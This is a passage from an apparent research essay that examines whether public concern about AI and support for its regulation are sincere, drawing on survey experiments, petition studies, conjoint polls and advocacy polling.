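This is a little surprising because research on the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media sway others more than oneself, usually links a larger gap between the two perceived effects with more support for restrictions. A likely explanation is that confident users expect regulation to get in their way, while lessons for other people require nothing of them.

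A gap score also mixes two beliefs. Suppose Ana rates her own ability 6 out of 7 and other people's 4, while Ben rates himself 4 and others 2. Both have a gap of 2, but Ana is confident in herself and Ben is pessimistic about the public. If opposition to regulation comes mainly from people like Ana, it has little to do with what they believe about others. Unlike most of the research on AI use, Chung and colleagues measured support for regulation, but the beliefs they measured were about other people's abilities, not their opinions.

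### The nearest evidence on worry and regulation

No published survey seems to have asked people how many others worry about AI risk or want AI regulated. The most similar studies are about other subjects, so they provide only analogies.

Psychologists at Arizona State University and Boston College ran eight studies, with 6,464 participants in total, on institutions that protect future generations. In July 2024 they asked 1,000 American adults about 20 proposals, such as a tool to help Congress judge the long-term effects of its laws. None of the proposals concerned AI. Support ranged from 70% to 87%. Another 1,000 people then guessed how many Americans supported each proposal, and the average guess for each was 28 to 46 percentage points too low. Democrats and Republicans made similar errors.

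Some of that error may come from the questions. The researchers counted people who "somewhat" supported a proposal as supporters, on a scale with no neutral option, while people asked to guess how many Americans "support" it may have pictured firmer support. People may also have guessed 50% when they were unsure. Average support was about 80% and the average guess was about 41%, so that habit would account for 30 of the 39 points. It can't explain why so many people guessed below 50%.

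The researchers suggest that people may infer from the government's inaction that the public doesn't want it to act. By the same reasoning, someone who sees Congress fail to pass an AI law might conclude that voters don't care, although majorities tell pollsters they do.

Their last study was a correction experiment, in which everyone guesses how common a view is, a random half see the true figure, and everyone then gives their own opinion. Half of the 796 participants saw bar charts of the real support for ten proposals. Afterwards, this group estimated public support at 76%, compared with 50% in the other group. The group that saw the charts also supported the proposals more themselves, averaging 5.03 on a six-point scale against 4.71, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations.

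The figure seems to have raised support more than a moral argument did. A thought experiment about duties to future people raised support by 0.21 standard deviations in a similar online sample, but its effect was close to zero in a nationally representative sample. The proposals differed between the studies, so the comparison is rough.

*Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2025) reports the same kind of underestimation for moral concern, which is closer to worry about AI than policy support is. In two nationally representative samples, Americans underestimated how many future generations their fellow citizens care about.

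Researchers have studied people's perceptions of others' opinions for longer on climate change than on AI. In *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, Mildenberger and Tingley asked 1,815 Americans in March 2014 whether they agreed that global warming is happening, and what percentage of the population would agree. Both those who agreed and those who disagreed underestimated that percentage. A survey in China gave similar results.

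People also assumed that others were like themselves. In 2015, 64% of Americans expected their country to keep its climate agreement with China. Those who expected this guessed that 59% of Americans did too, while those who didn't expect it guessed that 40% did. Similarly, people who worry about AI would probably guess that more people share their worry than calmer people would guess. This makes surveys hard to interpret, because people's own views will correlate with their guesses about others even if the guesses don't influence the views.

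The analogies can't show whether people overestimate or underestimate how much others worry about AI. People may underestimate it, as they do with climate change. But news coverage may have convinced them that everyone else is terrified, and the adoption studies found that people overestimate how negative others are. People could also make both errors at once if they think others are less interested in AI than they are.

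### Why a correction changes what people say

Suppose people in a correction experiment on AI regulation learned that 64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and then became more likely to say so themselves. The figure could have changed the audience they had in mind or given them evidence about AI, or they may have wanted to please the researcher.

The audience affects whether people speak. *Climate of silence* reports two studies in which people who were concerned about climate change kept quiet when they thought others didn't share their concern, because they expected to seem less competent if they spoke up. Correcting the misperception made them more willing to discuss the subject without changing their views, since they were already concerned.

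People can be wrong about how harshly others will judge them, as well as about what others think. *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* (Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues, 2025) examines people who consider changing their minds on polarising issues. Such people expect more condemnation from political peers than they would get, and tend to hide their new views, according to *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026). A Republican who has come to favour strict AI laws might therefore stay silent even if he knows that many other Republicans agree with him.

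Correcting people's beliefs about what others think can also change their views by giving them new evidence. Mildenberger and Tingley told a random group of Americans that 98% of Chinese people believe global warming is happening, which raised support for the climate agreement by 0.35 points on their scale. Few Americans worry about what the Chinese public thinks of them, so they were probably not trying to impress a new audience. The figure gave them a reason to expect that China would keep its side of the deal. Mildenberger and Tingley attribute nearly 40% of the effect to changed beliefs about what Chinese citizens expected of their government, but their reported estimates (0.09 out of 0.35) put the share at about 26%. A similar study on AI could tell Americans how many Chinese people want AI regulated.

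More often the two explanations are hard to separate. In *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025), British residents imagined that they were new employees at a consulting firm. They read whether others at the firm usually consulted an AI tool or a senior analyst, which of the two they themselves had chosen, and that the client disliked their report. They reported more regret when they had gone against the norm. They also regretted choosing AI more than choosing the analyst, but less so where AI was the norm. A participant might regret breaking with her colleagues because they would think less of her, or because she should have inferred from their habit which source was better. Whether the norm came from colleagues or from a superior made no significant difference.

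Participants in a correction experiment can often work out its purpose. The people who saw the bar charts guessed a number, learned that it was too low, and then had to state their own view. Some may have expressed more support to please the psychologists.

To separate these explanations, a researcher has to vary both what people know and who sees their answers. In a study of AI regulation, the researcher would tell a random half of the participants the true level of public support and show the rest an equally prominent figure on another subject. Half of each group would answer in view of other participants, and half anonymously. A month later, a different organisation would ask everyone the same question in an anonymous survey on many topics. The table shows where the correction should change answers under each explanation.

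| Reason for the change | Answer that others see | Anonymous answer | Anonymous answer to another organisation a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| New audience | Yes | No | No |
| New evidence about AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pleasing the researcher | Yes | Yes | No |

People might forget the figure within a month, so the last survey should check whether they remember it. Self-image could also slightly change the anonymous answers.

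The experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* used half of this design, comparing visible with hidden AI use. Workers' concern for their image lowered their performance, regardless of how good they believed the AI was.

In the second stage of their trial, Incekara-Hafalir and Li plan to tell half of 300 students how much employers value AI skills. They will then measure whether students find undisclosed AI use morally acceptable, both by asking directly and with a list experiment, in which students report only how many statements on a list they agree with. If the information changed the direct answers but not the list-experiment results, students would probably be changing what they say rather than what they think. But each of the four groups has only 75 students. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the trial can reliably detect a change in the list-experiment results only if it exceeds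 about 65 percentage points.

The design in the table is more practical because it doesn't need a list experiment. Suppose the correction moves visible answers by 0.37 standard deviations, as in the study of future generations, but doesn't move anonymous answers. About 230 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If anonymous answers moved half as much as visible ones, each group would need about 920 people.

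Local data centres would be a good first case for testing whether people judge others' opinions correctly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans oppose new ones in their area, 21% support them and 30% are neutral. People who live near a proposed site face a real audience of neighbours at public meetings, and a survey of the same town would show whether they were right about what that audience thinks.

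## What people do when a view costs them something

It takes an evening to speak against a data centre at a town meeting, but only a few seconds to oppose one in a poll. A costly measure records actions that take money, time or effort, such as donating or signing a petition. These demands discourage people from professing a worry they don't have, but they also discourage many who are sincerely worried, so the share who act on a view doesn't tell us how many sincerely hold it.

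### Why a worried person might not sign

Suppose a woman would pay $1,000 to see a strict AI law pass. A petition for the law needs 100,000 signatures, and she thinks there is one chance in 100,000 that hers will decide the matter. Her signature is then worth one cent to her as a way of getting the law. If she values the time it takes to sign at 50 cents, she has no practical reason to do it. She may also have only an hour a month for politics and spend it on her children's school, which matters more to her.

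Since one signature rarely changes anything, most people who sign must get something from the act itself. That could be the satisfaction of acting on a worry, or the approval of people who see their names. For each of the four people in the table, signing would take time worth 50 cents.

| Person | Satisfaction from signing | Approval if others see it | Signs in private? | Signs in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
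| Worried | 60 cents | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Worried, but thinks petitions are pointless | 20 cents | 0 | No | No |
| Worried, with colleagues who mock such fears | 60 cents | −40 cents | Yes | No |
| Not worried, with friends who admire signers | 0 | 70 cents | No | Yes |

Suppose a private petition gets two signatures, both from worried people. A public one also gets two, but one comes from someone who isn't worried. A signature that others can see is a signal to them as well as a sacrifice, so the number of signatures can stay the same while the people who sign change.

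Researchers can reduce social signalling by letting people act anonymously, for example when they donate part of their survey payment to a charity. Wang's registered trial also measures donations. Even an anonymous donor may give partly to think well of herself, but the donation still costs her money.

A rate of action is also hard to interpret without a comparison. In an invented example, 64% of people want the government to do more about AI, and 3% sign a petition asking for it. Another 64% figure comes from a poll on whether people want shorter hospital waits. If 3% sign a petition for those too, the low figure reflects how people treat petitions. If 6% sign it, support for action on AI looks weaker than the 64% figure implies. A researcher would need about 750 people per petition to have an 80% chance of telling 3% from 6%.

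### A petition in three countries

Nobody seems to have made that comparison for AI, but researchers have offered people real petitions to sign. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the survey of 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians that found widespread pessimism about AI and jobs. The survey ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024.

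The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. Three groups each read a short speech by a fictitious politician, and the control group read nothing. The optimistic speech predicted new jobs and promised policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised both to promote automation and AI and to protect workers. Those who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

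Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Next, they could choose one or none of three Change.org petitions that matched the three speeches. A link on the last screen let them sign the petition they had chosen. The petitions were about work and wages, so the experiment measured views on policy but not worry about AI escaping human control.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition. Across all four groups, about 43% said they would sign and roughly 3% (320 people) did, or about one in 15 of those who said they would.

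The other 14 were not necessarily insincere. The polling company didn't let the researchers put the link beside the question, so people reached it only at the end of a survey that took about 15 minutes, and then had to visit another website. Some may have forgotten why they cared, and others may have felt that saying yes was enough. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the American population would produce 6.8 million signatures. That would be a large number for any cause, but most Americans will never be invited to sign at the end of a survey.

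The speeches had different effects on what people said the government should do and on what they said they would do themselves. The table shows the change relative to the control group, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
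| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech made people more likely to say that politicians should act, but hardly more willing to offer a signature. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on willingness to sign is about −1.7 to +3.3 points, so the speech almost certainly had a smaller effect on willingness than on stated demand for action. The balanced speech raised demand but lowered willingness to sign.

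Perhaps the speeches changed only what was on people's minds when they answered. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again, and the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. Some people may have been agreeing with a text they had just read, or trying to please whoever wrote it. They could also have changed their minds sincerely and then changed them back, since Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen in the meantime.

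In the same follow-up, half of the participants said they had become or would become politically active on the topic. Mostly they meant talking to family, friends and colleagues, which takes little effort and always has an audience.

### From a private choice to a public signature

Change.org is a public website, so a signature there can also be a signal. Because of this, Battiston and colleagues added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country beforehand, so that the first real signers wouldn't worry about being easy to identify.

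The signatures still looked different from the choices people had announced in the survey.

| Petition | Share of the control group's announced choices | Share of actual signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 38% | 36% |
| Balanced | 36% | 52% |
| Optimistic | 27% | 12% |

The speeches can't explain much of this shift, because they raised the balanced petition's share of announced choices by only two or three points overall. Concern for reputation might explain more. In the follow-up, people rated the balanced petition as the most politically correct of the three, and expected it and the pessimistic petition to attract far more signatures than the optimistic one. Even those who had chosen the optimistic petition expected this. Some AI enthusiasts may therefore have been willing to choose the optimistic petition but not to sign it.

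But enthusiasts also have less reason to act. A person who likes where AI is heading can do nothing and get what she wants, while someone who fears for workers needs the government to change course. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have offered a random half of the participants a petition that showed only the number of signatures. If the optimistic petition did much better without names, reputation would be the likelier explanation.

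### Why politicians left the subject alone

Battiston and colleagues wanted to know why so few parties had campaigned on AI when so many voters wanted action. They measured polarisation as 4 × *O* × *P*, where *O* is the share of people who choose the optimistic side and *P* the share who choose the pessimistic side. The score is 1 if people split evenly between the two sides and 0 if nobody chooses one of them. In the control group, the score was about 0.4 (4 × 0.27 × 0.38) for the petition choices people announced and about 0.17 (4 × 0.12 × 0.36) for the actual signatures.

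The speeches also tended to weaken people's earlier beliefs. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the other two raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. A party that wants to mobilise its own supporters gains little from a message that moves people towards the middle.

The researchers suggest further reasons for the parties' silence. Nobody yet knows which workers will win or lose from AI, so parties don't know whom to court. And all three speeches, even the pessimistic one, raised support for the policies a left-wing party would normally offer (redistribution, regulation and education) by similar small amounts, perhaps because reading any speech made people tick more boxes.

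This explanation fits 2024 better than 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres have become prominent in major midterm races. A data centre has a known location, and its neighbours know what they stand to lose, so the uncertainty that kept parties quiet about jobs doesn't apply.

### Which dangers move people to act

People may also be more willing to act on some dangers of AI than on others. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tested this in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act.

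Environmental harms scored highest on the trial's index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Social Change Lab has an interest in the subject. Its director asks donors for $52,750, in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, to test which messages move people to act. An organisation with that aim would welcome a high rate of signing, but it has no obvious reason to want extinction to come last.

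More than 25% signed the petition in this British trial, compared with 3% in the three-country experiment. Greater sincerity among the British is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two studies used different petitions, ran at different times and gave participants different things to read beforehand, and the three-country experiment put its link where few people would follow it. Because circumstances can change the rate this much, neither figure measures the share of people who are truly concerned.

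*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), an earlier message test with 1,063 people, also found that existential risk mobilised people least, in every demographic group. Its result on jobs differed from the British trial's, as jobs were one of its two most mobilising themes, along with risks to children.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That people do so little about this risk could mean that some of the concern is display, but the model of the petition-signer predicts the same inaction from people who are sincerely terrified. A villager can believe that her signature might stop a local data centre, but she can hardly expect it to save humanity, so she has less reason to act on the larger fear.

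Researchers could test this by varying how much the action seems to achieve. They could tell some participants that a legislator has promised to hold a hearing on catastrophic AI risk if 500 constituents ask for one, provided this is true. If many more people then signed, helplessness would explain much of the earlier inaction. If signing barely rose, while many people signed an equally effective petition on data centres, the fear of extinction would seem weaker than people say it is.

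### Making people choose

Studying people's actions is expensive, so most pollsters instead ask people to choose between two things they might want. The choice has no real consequences for respondents, but it is harder to answer just to look good, because picking one attractive option means giving up the other.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, uses a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States took part. Each saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare.

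Each proposal combined three features: whether it aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI, whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. A respondent who chose a safety rule written by technology firms over an innovation rule written by the government might have done so because of its purpose or because of who wrote it, so no single choice reveals her reason. Because the features vary at random, researchers can still estimate the average effect of each one across many choices.

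People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People slightly preferred government to firms and international to national rules. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. Allowing for that, people chose safety about 60% of the time when a pair offered one safety proposal and one innovation proposal.

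That preference is clear but mild. People chose whichever proposal came first on the screen 56% of the time, so the order of the proposals affected choices more than half as much as the difference between safety and innovation did. This suggests that many respondents were close to indifferent.

Respondents in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States preferred safety most strongly, while in China the preference was not statistically significant. Left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ, which counts against the idea that they were signalling party loyalty. People who saw AI as riskier favoured safety more strongly, as one would expect if they meant what they said. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the preference for safety was slightly stronger among those who passed, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

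The design has two weaknesses as a test of sincerity. With only three features, anyone who wants to look good can easily spot "people's safety" as the caring choice. Respondents also didn't have to accept any downside, such as lower wages or slower medical research, in return for more safety.

### Slowing down or staying ahead of China

The trade-off that American politicians mention most is between slowing AI down and staying ahead of China. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, while slightly under half gave high priority to competing with China. But people rated each goal separately, so the poll doesn't show which one they would give up.

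In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and possibly fall behind other countries, to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep the lead.

The 63% could all mean what they say and still care about a trade race. A voter can believe that AI might destroy humanity and also that a Chinese company would build the same system with fewer precautions, so that slowing down at home would make the danger worse. "A real possibility" could also mean 1% to one respondent and 50% to another.

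People who say they accept slowing AI down haven't proved their sincerity either, because they give up nothing by saying so. Trump has opposed slowing down on the grounds that China would gain an advantage, so a Republican who mentions China may have reasoned about the risk or may just be supporting Trump.

### Polls by an organisation that wants regulation

The AI Policy Institute has published many forced-choice polls on AI regulation, and it has a stake in the results. Daniel Colson founded it to advocate for oversight that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The institute says its role is to shape public opinion as well as measure it, and it hopes to use polls to pressure lawmakers.

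*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels on 10 and 11 June. Respondents repeatedly chose between two policies or said they weren't sure.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | A ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
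| A ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

The last two rows are the most useful for interpreting the answers. Both questions worded the ban the same way, but support for it fell by 19 points, from 57%, when people could choose data centres with rules instead. So a third of the support for the ban depended on how bad the alternative was. The 57% alone doesn't show that most voters flatly reject data centres, because many who backed the ban would accept one on conditions.

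The questions make people choose, but rarely require them to give up much. The question about data centre rules included safety requirements, transparency and retraining for workers, but didn't mention who would pay. A harder question would be whether people support mandatory standards that might raise the price of AI services by a fifth or delay new medicines by a year.

Some of the institute's questions involve no choice between policies. In one, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Agreeing is easy, and it is hard to imagine anyone feeling good about refusing. The institute's interests can't be the only reason for such high figures, because Quinnipiac University, which has no comparable campaign, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In both cases, respondents could support something attractive without giving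 anything up.

### A poll written with an opponent

Critics had accused the AI Policy Institute of slanting its earlier polls on SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. In September 2024, the institute responded by drafting a new poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes the results from 1,018 likely California voters.

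The first question described the bill and each side's main argument. Opponents feared it would concentrate power in a few companies and harm open-source AI, while supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. A second question gave more arguments, and a third named prominent people and organisations on both sides.

| What respondents read | For the bill | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
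|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description and main arguments | 62% | 25% | 68% | 53% |
| More arguments | 54% | 28% | 61% | 46% |
| Named supporters and critics | 48% | 33% | 50% | 47% |

A large majority still supported the bill when the question used fair wording that an opponent had agreed to, so its support did not come from biased questions. But the lead shrank from 37 points to 15 as people learned more about the dispute. Many of the supporters in the first row were evidently only weakly attached to their answer.

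The final row seems to reflect party cues. Between the second and third questions, support fell by 11 points among Democrats and rose by one among Republicans. The third question named two leading Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed, among the bill's critics, and Elon Musk among its supporters. However, the arguments also changed between the questions, and some Democrats may sincerely have taken Pelosi's opposition as a reason to doubt the bill.

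A better survey would remove the names from the third question for a random half of respondents. It would also ask everyone how much they would pay in higher prices for the bill's protections. The institute already had enough respondents for both changes, though the estimates for each party would be rough.

### Do personal stakes change opinions?

AI already harms some people, and others expect it to harm them. Most of the evidence suggests that their opinions about regulation follow that harm only loosely. If the link were close, their opinions would be hard to dismiss as social signalling, because people would be asking for what benefits them.

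Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed 5,147 American and German adults aged 18 to 55 who were working or looking for work in early 2019. The questions were about digital technologies and automation in general, not AI risk. More than half expected these technologies to raise unemployment, and over a quarter worried about losing their own jobs within five years. The kind of job people had was strongly related to their worry about themselves, but not to their worry about the country.

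The researchers also told a random group about a study of several countries, which found that robots had not reduced total employment. This lowered concern about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, mainly among people who were pessimistic about technology. But the pessimists still wanted the same policies. Optimists wanted less government action, and people in the middle wanted slightly more.

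The pessimists' demand for policy therefore didn't depend much on the worry that had just shrunk. Perhaps they cared more about inequality, which the information didn't address. They may also have favoured government action on principle, or out of loyalty to a political side. People often have several reasons for wanting a policy, so they aren't necessarily insincere if they still want it after losing one.

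In the three-country experiment, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points among people over 65, most of whom no longer have a job to lose. Among manual workers it seemed to lower willingness by about five points, though that could be chance. Battiston and colleagues looked at many subgroups, so either result could be a fluke, but they conclude that people were thinking about society more than about themselves. They also cite a more personal experiment by Anelli and others, in which workers watched videos of language models doing the main task of their own occupation. This changed the workers' support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation, but not their support for ordinary redistribution.

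Other researchers gave workers a small but real grievance against an algorithm. In February 2023 they recruited Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and 1,502 completed the study. Workers could get a task that paid $3 or one that paid $1. The researchers told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their task, and told the others that a named member of staff had. In fact the choice was random, and everyone did the same work.

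Several days later, the workers took a survey that appeared to come from a different employer, so they had little reason to please the first one. It asked whether algorithms should replace people in public decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. These questions concern the use of AI in government, not AI risk or its regulation. Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to the workers' answers, even among those who had lost the better-paid task because of its decision.

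About 73% of the workers whose boss was an algorithm remembered this correctly, and they were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the work. The same survey could also detect changes of opinion, since workers whose task involved reading mostly favourable expert comments about AI were slightly more supportive of its use in government several days later.

This null result shows that people don't automatically turn a bad experience with an algorithm into a political view, but not that their political views are for display. A worker may see no connection between losing $2 and a parole hearing, and someone who answers out of concern for prisoners has no reason to let her own pay affect the answer. The result also leaves open what would happen with larger stakes, since losing a career to AI could change a person's mind about regulation even if losing a bonus doesn't.

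Researchers can't assign layoffs at random, but they can study the ones companies announce. They could survey employees of a large firm before and after the firm says that AI will replace one department, and compare that department with the others. If the threatened workers began to want stricter AI laws, their own interests would be part of the reason. If they didn't, they might still be worried but think that no law would come in time to save their jobs.
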